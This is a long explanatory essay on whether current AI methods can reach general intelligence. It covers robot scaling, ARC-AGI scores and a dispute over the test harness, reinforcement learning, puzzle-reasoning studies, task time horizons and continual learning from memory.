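Lower error did lead to more skill. In simulation, models learned to move an arm to a target with about 10²⁰ operations, and with about 3 × 10²⁰ they could do so while holding an object. They began to steer around an obstacle at about 10²¹ and to push an object towards a target at about 10²². At first, more compute didn't reliably help with the obstacle, and small models often beat larger ones. Using sharper images and training models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two in the last phase of training solved this and also lowered E. On Khoja and Hiscott's scale,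 these changes would count as business as usual, but without them much of the extra compute would have been wasted on the obstacle task.

The researchers also tested the models on a real robot arm, alongside π0.5, a model that follows text instructions and produces movements directly.

| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
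| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The larger RoboJEPA model did better on all three tasks, but neither version was reliable. The 27% for picking and placing isn't directly comparable with V-JEPA 2's higher scores, because RoboJEPA received only an image of the final state and had to find the intermediate steps itself. The comparison with π0.5 isn't like for like either. Zholus and colleagues suggest that π0.5 failed at lifting because the data used to adapt it to this type of robot consists mostly of picking and placing.

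Robots trained in other ways show similar trends. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites an analysis of 327 papers in which robots generally improved with data, model size and compute according to power laws, the type of formula that also describes how language models improve. The variety of the data matters more than the quantity. In one study, more examples from the same places soon stopped helping, but new places and objects continued to help. Using this finding, four people collected enough data in an afternoon to train robots that succeeded about 90% of the time at two tasks in new surroundings.

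The survey also cautions that many studies measure prediction error, which doesn't reliably predict whether a robot will succeed, and that success rates often come from only tens or hundreds of attempts. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that the existing laws also don't show how a robot would improve if it kept learning after deployment.

The most immediate problem for many robots is a shortage of data. *Physical AI* cites an estimate that the largest datasets of people operating robots by remote control contain about a year of experience. A person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train vision-language models. The company Generalist AI says it has trained on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation, which is still only about 31 years. Video of people using their hands is much cheaper to collect. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that robots became steadily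 more dexterous as pretraining increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of such video, with no sign of diminishing returns.

These findings suggest a plausible way for known methods to produce better robots, but they also show how inefficiently robots learn. A four-year-old can pick up most small objects after only about 16,000 waking hours. As with Chollet's argument about efficiency, this inefficiency matters most for skills that few people have recorded.

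Precise work may also need more than data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) notes that most research on scaling in robotics has aimed at a wider range of tasks, while a robot's precision remains limited by its manipulation data. *Physical AI* describes a simulation study in which the number of demonstrations a robot needed followed this formula:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

In an illustrative case, a robot that needs 100 demonstrations when the permitted error in position is 2 millimetres above the limit of the system's precision would need 10,000 at 1 millimetre above the limit and 100 million at half a millimetre. No number of demonstrations would take it past the limit, but a camera on its wrist or a more skilled demonstrator could lower the limit.

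## Whether AI reasoning carries over to unfamiliar problems

Critics of present methods also say that AI systems lack robust, human-like reasoning. The phrase combines three requirements: a system must be able to solve new kinds of problems, succeed reliably, and reason by the steps people use. A student who solves an unfamiliar geometry problem by a strange method but makes careless mistakes in a third of her homework meets only the first.

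AGI doesn't have to reason the way people do if the standard is matching what a capable person can do. Human reasoning has odd weaknesses, and a machine that copied it exactly would share them. Griggs and Cox (1982) asked people which cards they would have to turn over to check whether a rule held. About 73% chose correctly when the rule was about the legal drinking age, but nobody did when a rule with the same logic was about letters and numbers.

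Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that strong performance isn't the same as cognition, which also involves lasting memory, self-monitoring and revising beliefs in response to experience. But a system that can't revise its beliefs will eventually give wrong answers, so a good enough performance test can detect the problem. A model's reasoning steps matter mainly as evidence of how it will perform on other problems. If it gets its answers through a shortcut, it will probably fail where the shortcut doesn't work, and its reasoning may reveal this in advance.

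### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that a system couldn't pass them by remembering answers, which makes them the most direct evidence of how well AI reasons about new kinds of problem. The small puzzle below works like those in the first version, from 2019. Each grid has three rows, separated by slashes. A 0 is an empty cell, and the other digits are colours.

| | Input | Output |
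|---|---|---|
| First example | 0 4 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 4 0 |
| Second example | 4 0 0 / 0 0 7 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 4 0 7 |
| Test | 0 4 0 / 6 7 0 / 0 0 0 | ? |

Several rules fit the first example. The coloured cell might move down two rows, the whole grid might flip upside down, or the cell might fall until something stops it. In the second example, the 7 starts in the middle row and ends at the bottom. Flipping the grid would leave it in the middle, and moving it down two rows would push it off the grid, so of these rules, only falling fits both examples. In the test grid, the 6 and the 7 fall to the bottom row and the 4 lands on the 7, which gives 0 0 0 / 0 4 0 / 6 7 0. Neither example showed one cell landing on another, but people know that objects don't pass through each other.

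Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and people solve one in about 30 seconds on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the latest version. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but a puzzle may require applying several rules in sequence or inferring what a symbol means. People take about five minutes to solve one.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small games instead. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", and tried to avoid making the games resemble existing ones.

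ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the tasks in each version, but this figure describes people as a group. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private tasks in the first version. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people tried each task, and at least two solved it.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on how many actions a player takes. According to The Decoder, the score for each level is the number of actions in the human baseline divided by the number the model takes, squared and capped at 100%. If the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, it gets 25%. A model can therefore finish every game and still have a low score.

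### How quickly the scores rose

Progress on the first version was slow until the methods changed. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a system reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on each puzzle's examples before it answers. OpenAI's reasoning models then did better. Models without such reasoning still did poorly in 2026, despite years of larger pretraining runs. At least for this test, then, progress required an advance of the size Khoja and Hiscott call a standard breakthrough.

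ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reported that o3 scored no higher than 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at the settings that ran properly. ARC Prize recorded that by December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54%. The scores for ARC-AGI-3 start lower and rise faster. The March figure comes from The Decoder, and the May figure from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Both July figures for Claude Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and GPT-6 Astra's score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

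| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | o3 | Under 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95% (OpenAI's own figure) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
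| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize also studied how Astra played and found that it wrote itself notes in a compact, algebra-like shorthand, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make in what order. With a different harness that let it run code, it wrote a small program to navigate a maze game, then added others to fight guards and predict patrols. It also checked its predictions against what happened. This is much closer to working out how a game works than to recalling a similar one.

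### The dispute over the harness

With another harness, Astra scored 99.9%. Both harnesses present the same games, but they differ in what the model keeps between moves.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the problem with the standard harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to interpret the game again at every turn, and eventually couldn't see how the game had begun.

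OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaces a conversation with a summary when it grows too long. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as much. ARC Prize later added a "Provider Adapter" harness with the same two features, and Astra scored 99.9% with it. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than Astra scored at maximum effort with the standard harness.

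The two organisations draw different conclusions. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, choosing for itself what to write down. It also thinks different companies' models can be compared only if they use the same interface. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so removing that reasoning causes confusion that customers don't encounter. Chollet largely accepted the new settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but not to general settings available to every customer.

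The 99.9% score seems more relevant to whether reasoning carries over, because people who play the games remember why they made their last move, and the adapter contains no hints about the games. The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies, and it suggests that Astra is worse at deciding what to write down than at working out rules. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for one summer.

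With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quoted at the launch, called this "effectively reaching human parity". OpenAI had estimated that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games. But the measure counts only actions in the game, not computation or anything the model learned in training. Under Chollet's theory of intelligence, that earlier experience should count against the model.

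### How unfamiliar the problems still are

A company can weaken a test of novelty without seeing the private problems by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then training on the successful attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* says the benchmark's developers believe something like this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. While solving puzzles written as grids of integers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

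The Decoder reports similar doubts about Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used.

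Nobody has reported a similar check on Astra. Practice on related games could explain part of its score, but the private games required it to find rules it hadn't been given, and it found them with fewer actions than most people. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. These features give a player much more guidance than a manager has when deciding which of a company's problems to work on.

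### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities

Reasoning models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning (RL), so critics ask whether it teaches them anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual problems. It gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models usually overtook them when both had hundreds.

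For example, suppose the original model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained one will solve only the first. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and that it narrows the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiments, training on a stronger model's answers did add new abilities.

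Other researchers questioned the measure. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, one of the contests the study used, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. They found that models trained with RL then stayed ahead no matter how many attempts were allowed.

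Longer and more varied training can also change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps. It learned to solve some tasks that the original model had never solved in any number of attempts. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues invented operations on strings of letters so that pretraining couldn't have covered them. They taught a model the individual operations, then used RL to train it on combinations of two. Afterwards, the model could handle longer combinations that it hadn't practised.

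RL therefore appears able to create new skills by combining old ones, if pretraining supplies the old ones and the model sometimes succeeds during training. This supports the known-methods view, since much human problem-solving also consists of combining familiar steps. But all these experiments used models far smaller than Astra, and none shows RL producing a basic concept that pretraining left out.

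### Research mathematics and everyday scenes

Known methods have done best in mathematics. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 research-level problems. Epoch later found many errors in the benchmark and published a corrected set with 43 problems in this tier. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on that set. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, it then solved the only problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. These problems have definite answers that a program can check, so the score doesn't establish that the reasoning behind every answer was sound.

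OpenAI has since published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). They include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check each logical step. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have had only days to read the manuscripts, so it is too early to say how many are correct or how many are important.

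Ability in mathematics doesn't guarantee ability elsewhere. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. The same model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, partly because of the harness used to run it.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, found another large gap between people and AI models. They collected 522 questions about photographs and videos that an attentive adult can answer without any expertise, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone running after a bus has stopped. Twenty people got 93.1% right. Astra got 53.6% right at maximum reasoning effort, and most of the 25 models scored below 40%. Without the photographs and videos, Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so it could rarely guess the answer from the wording alone.

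The researchers kept only questions on which independent reviewers agreed, which favours problems that people find obvious, but the difference is hard to explain by this alone. They attribute 53% of the models' failures to errors in perception and 41% to errors in inferring something the picture doesn't show, such as a motive or an earlier event. They attribute only 5% to faulty logic applied to the right facts. Models did worst on social questions. This suggests that models have much more trouble establishing the relevant facts than reasoning logically from them.

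*ARC-AGI-3* explains the contrast with mathematics by arguing that reasoning models do well where pretraining has covered the subject and a program can verify exactly whether an answer is right. Mathematics meets both conditions, but nobody has a program that can check an explanation of why a man stopped running. The paper adds that human reasoning isn't limited by knowledge of a subject in this way. That is an overstatement, since people did much worse on the card problem when it concerned letters and numbers, but people clearly need far less practice in each new area.

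Guo and colleagues think this visual intuition doesn't come simply from more inference compute, and more reasoning effort brought only modest gains. Newer models raised scores much more, from 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 23.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 44.6% for Opus 5.5. Ordinary people still do much better than the models, as they do on iPhone tasks, but the trend gives little support to the idea that known methods have stopped working.

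### Apple's study of longer puzzles

Before these results, the best-known evidence against reasoning models was Apple's study *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so seven discs take 127 moves and ten take 1,023.

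"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning. On easy puzzles, reasoning made little difference or hurt. It helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard ones accuracy fell to zero either way. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they hadn't reached their length limit. Giving a model the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the collapse, which seemed to show that the model couldn't even follow instructions.

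Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude's help and later said had begun as a joke. He pointed out that some models had stopped because a full answer would have been too long. He also noted that Apple's program had marked models wrong for failing to solve versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, that had no solution. When he asked for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, models could write one.

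Output limits explain only part of the result. If writing down a move takes about ten tokens, 15 discs require about 330,000 tokens, far above the limit of 64,000. But the models also failed with ten discs, which require only about 10,000. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still had trouble with about eight discs, even when they could work in stages, but they solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable ones.

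Rare errors may explain much of the rest. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will solve a seven-disc puzzle in 88% of attempts, a ten-disc puzzle in 36%, and a 15-disc puzzle essentially never. The drop looks like a sudden loss of reasoning, even though the model's accuracy on each move is unchanged.

Later systems can follow such procedures for much longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a simple task with many steps, and GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in one go. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which took more than a million moves, without a mistake. They assigned each move to a separate run of a small model and took votes among several runs to catch errors. People had to divide up the task and supply the strategy, so the result reflects engineering more than the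 model's own reasoning. Apple's results still fairly describe early reasoning models working without tools, but they are poor evidence of a permanent limit.

### Success half the time and success most of the time

Longer tasks give errors more chances to occur, so a single figure for how much work a model can do may mislead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often a model completes each one. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the fitted success rate is 50%. The model may take much less time.

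In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it could complete about half of the tasks that take human experts that long. Its 80% horizon was only about three hours, so the length of task it can handle depends heavily on how often it is allowed to fail. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length, so the real gap between the two horizons could be larger.

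In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task:

success rate = 2^(−t / h)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task and h is the 50% horizon. With h at 16 hours, the formula gives an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is shorter than the formula predicts, probably because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and a model may be unable to do some short ones. If so, the true 99% horizon is probably also shorter than 14 minutes.

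AGI doesn't require a success rate of 100%, since people make mistakes too, and METR bases its times on human attempts that succeeded. How much reliability matters depends on the job. If a program can check the result, a company can run a model several times and keep the attempt that passes. It can't do that with a bank transfer or a letter to a client. For such work, a system that succeeds half the time may save little labour, because someone has to check everything it does.

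### The Einstein test

Even a system that solves problems reliably needs somebody to pose them. FrontierMath supplies the questions, and most famous conjectures in mathematics are questions that people thought worth asking. Hassabis has proposed a harder test of originality, in which developers would train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915.

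Passing the test would be very strong evidence that a system can produce new concepts, as long as its training data contained no later physics and nobody guided it towards the answer. A failure would tell us less about AGI, because almost no physicist of the time would have passed, and a system can match a capable human without matching Einstein.

Nobody has run the test with a model comparable to today's best. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained Ranke-4B, a family of models for historians, on text from before several cut-off dates, the earliest being 1913. They had about 80 billion tokens, roughly a seventeenth of the amount used to train Chinchilla in 2022. Michael Hla made a more direct attempt in *Machina Mirabilis* (2026), training a small model on text from before 1900 and giving it descriptions of experiments that had puzzled physicists. It sometimes produced promising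 statements, such as that light comes in definite quantities of energy, but it didn't develop a theory.

Both models are too weak for their failure to mean much, since we wouldn't expect a modern model of the same size to produce general relativity either. The shortage of old text is also hard to fix, because present methods need far more text than survives in digital form from 1911 or earlier. Einstein read only a tiny part of what people had written by then, so a fair test may have to wait for a method that learns from much less data.

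## Whether AI can learn on the job and correct its memory

Learning from little data matters in ordinary jobs too, because much of what an employee needs to know isn't in any training set. Suppose a new employee in a small company's billing department learns in her first week that one customer rejects invoices without an order number, that the tax codes in the staff handbook are out of date, and that the printer often jams. If her memory works well, she remembers the rule about order numbers and gradually forgets about the printer. She replaces the old tax codes in her memory and remembers to recheck the invoices on which she used them. She also applies what she learned to new cases, so when a similar customer signs up, she asks whether they need order numbers too.

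Computers store records easily, but it is harder for an AI system to choose what to keep, revise it when it proves false or out of date, and use it in new cases.

### Three places to keep experience

The simplest place to store what a model learns on the job is its context window. The software running the model keeps earlier work in the window, and the model rereads it with each new request. Researchers call this in-context learning. It takes no training and works immediately, but the window fills up and lasts only for a session, and the model may overlook a useful line among thousands of irrelevant ones.

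A store outside the model, such as a folder of notes or a database, can grow much larger, and people can read and edit it. How well it works depends on what the model saves and what it searches for. If a billing assistant saves a note under "purchase orders" and later searches for "invoice format", it may never find the note. If the note is wrong, the assistant may load the same mistake every time.

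Training can also store experience in a model's weights. The experience then takes up no room in the context window, and the model can use it without looking anything up. But individual memories in the weights are hard to find or delete. Each update also takes computation, may require new safety tests, and can damage the model's existing knowledge.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A network with two weights can show how learning one fact damages another. Suppose it calculates postage by adding a base price to a surcharge for parcels going abroad, and both start at zero. It first learns that a parcel abroad costs $10. Both weights contributed equally to the error, so training raises both to $5. It then learns that a domestic parcel costs $2. Only the base price affects that answer, so training lowers it from $5 to $2. The network now calculates $7 for a parcel abroad instead of $10, although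 that price has not changed.

The network could have stored both facts, since a base price of $2 and a surcharge of $8 would get both right, but nothing in training on domestic parcels alone favoured that combination. Repeatedly alternating between the two examples moves the weights steadily towards $2 and $8. Researchers call the sudden loss of old knowledge catastrophic forgetting, and call the repetition of old examples replay.

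Large models have billions of weights, but each weight affects many answers, so the same thing happens. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), Wang, Gupta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 short passages, one after another, and asked questions about them with the passages removed. Before studying the passages, the model answered 28.2% of the questions correctly. With a standard method of updating the weights, it answered 13.7% correctly just after studying each passage. By the end, it answered only 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages correctly.

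Developers can reduce forgetting through replay, by retraining a model on old and new data together. Replay is less convenient for a model that learns continuously, because someone has to store the old data and the amount to replay keeps growing. Other methods protect the weights that matter most to old tasks, or freeze the old weights and put new knowledge in added ones.

### Loss of plasticity

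A network that learns for a long time can also get worse at learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* by training a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs didn't lower its score. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

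A new network starts with small, random weights, which make its units respond to different things. Over thousands of tasks, some units stop responding to anything, others start to duplicate one another, and the weights grow large. The network then has fewer useful units for learning new tasks.

The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a few of the least useful units. It scores each unit roughly as follows:

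usefulness = average size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

The algorithm scores each unit by multiplying its average output by the total of its outgoing weights. A unit with an average output of 0.5 and outgoing weights totalling 4 scores 2. A unit with an average output of 2 but outgoing weights totalling 0.1 scores 0.2, because the rest of the network hardly uses what it produces. The algorithm replaces the low-scoring unit by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, so the change doesn't immediately disturb the network's answers. It also protects new units from replacement until they have had time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning well through thousands of tasks.

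The result supports the claim by Sutton, one of the study's authors, that standard training suits a network that learns once and then stops. But the remedy is a small addition to standard training, which suggests that fixing the fault may not require a paradigm shift. The remedy doesn't prevent forgetting, and the study's networks were tiny compared with today's language models. We can't infer from experiments on that scale how soon a model with a trillion parameters would lose its ability to learn, or whether the same remedy would work.

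### Whether a long enough context would do

A system that never changes its weights avoids both problems, which is the appeal of Amodei's suggestion that a context window could eventually hold months of experience. Text is much more compact than video, for which Hassabis's figures make this look remote. An office worker who reads and writes 60,000 words a day processes about 80,000 tokens. Over six months, or about 125 working days, that comes to 10 million tokens, only ten times what a million-token window holds.

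The memory requirement is harder to dismiss. Transformers usually store intermediate results for every token in the window to avoid recalculating them. In a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, these results take about 330 kilobytes per token, so 10 million tokens would need about 3.3 terabytes of fast memory for a single worker. Newer designs need considerably less, and engineers are good at reducing this sort of requirement.

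A bigger window doesn't help much, though, if the model makes poor use of what is in it. Wang and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter model on questions about long documents. With documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, it scored 32.5% without the document and only 38.0% with it in the window. With documents twice as long, the scores were 29.5% and 35.5%. Training the weights on the whole document raised the scores to 39.5% for the shorter documents and 41.5% for the longer ones. The model was small and the test used only 60 documents, so these results are weak evidence about the best systems.

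### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in *Continual Learning Bench*, which measures whether a system gets better at a job by doing it. The benchmark has six series of related problems: querying a database, working on a codebase, monitoring radio signals, forecasting disease outbreaks, forecasting sales and playing poker. Each series has a hidden pattern that pretraining couldn't have taught. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

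In the database series, a system answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The system can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the system has learned becomes false.

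A strong model could do well on such problems without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem, and calculated:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system saves 40% of its queries without experience and 60% with it, and the maximum is 100%, its gain is 20 of a possible 60 percentage points, or 33%.

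The table shows the average gain across the six series. "Plain context" means the system kept the record of its earlier work in its context window. With the notepad, the model kept notes and reread them at each step. Mem0 and ACE are dedicated memory systems, while Claude Code and Codex are commercial coding agents that automatically compress long conversations.

| Model | Plain context | Notepad | Other systems |
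|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – |

Plain context, the simplest method, produced the best result. ACE cost about $63 per run, over three times as much as plain context with the same model, for less than half the gain. But Mem0 equalled plain context with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than plain context with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the difference is within the margin of error.

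These results only partly support the long-context argument. Keeping everything was usually better than letting current software decide what to keep, but even the best system missed three-quarters of the possible improvement. A larger context window probably wouldn't have fixed this, because the systems often failed to use what they had already seen. They gave too much weight to the latest problems, or kept acting on an early mistake after feedback showed it was wrong. In the outbreak series they learned almost nothing, apparently because of misleading correlations.

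It's also unclear how bad a gain of 25% is, since nobody knows how much an ideal learner could achieve on most of these series. Stronger models have since come out, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but the more capable model didn't always learn more. Sonnet 4.6 had a larger gain than Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3 Flash had a larger gain than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Context, weights or both

Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes the weights. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) included such methods in their comparison in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, which used the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B. They gave it 109 tasks in four environments: repairing a software library, managing files, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and correcting database queries. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored these before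 it could learn from them, so a higher score meant that experience with earlier tasks had helped with a new one.

One method kept records of earlier attempts in the model's context window. Another used reinforcement learning to adjust a small set of added weights. A third, self-distillation, trained the model to imitate the answers it gives when shown a successful attempt or feedback on its own attempt.

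| Where the model kept its experience | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 28.8% |
| Weights, by self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Weights, by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Context | 49.4% |
| Context and weights, by reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

This model did much better with memory in its context than in its weights, though Brockman called it a detail whether a system's memory sits in its weights or in a file. Keeping only successful attempts worked better on average than keeping failures too.

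The model's behaviour explains some of the differences. With past attempts in its context window, it spent less time looking up things it had already seen, such as how to use an application, but it also skipped checks that the new task required. In one file-management task, it had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In one attempt with context alone, it found the right bill and the three roommates, but asked each of them for $31.25 and finished. In an attempt with both kinds of learning, it calculated the correct share of $29.75, sent the requests and read them back before finishing. All 16 attempts with both kinds of learning succeeded, compared with 10 of 16 with context alone.

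Adding reinforcement learning to the best context method raised average success by about two points, which is close to the uncertainty in the measurements. Updating the weights might matter more over a longer period. On the database tasks, the longest series, reinforcement learning alone did as well as context alone. But that series had only 44 tasks, about as many as a person in a new job handles in a few days.

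### Learning from feedback with fixed weights

An external store lets a system learn over longer periods without changing its weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested one on 97 simulated conversations with bank customers. The agent could always search about 700 bank policy documents. After each conversation, it also wrote a short rule for future use, such as what to do when a customer reports a particular problem. It went through the set four times. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, so independent tests would be valuable.

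Some agents were told only whether they had succeeded, while others also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table shows the average success over all four rounds.

| Model | No memory | Told whether it succeeded | Given corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

Each model's notes also helped the other model. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with the rules Claude had collected, and Claude improved to 31.4% with Mistral's. This gives notes an advantage over learning stored in a model's weights, because a company can keep its notes when it changes models.

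The agents improved almost entirely on conversations they had already had, which the averages obscure. In the first round, Mistral with corrections completed 9 of the 97 tasks, compared with 6 for Mistral without memory, a difference small enough to be chance. By then its store held rules from dozens of other tasks, but they didn't noticeably help with new ones. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule, which is plausible. The study shows that an agent can learn to handle a recurring problem, but not that it can apply the lesson to a different one.

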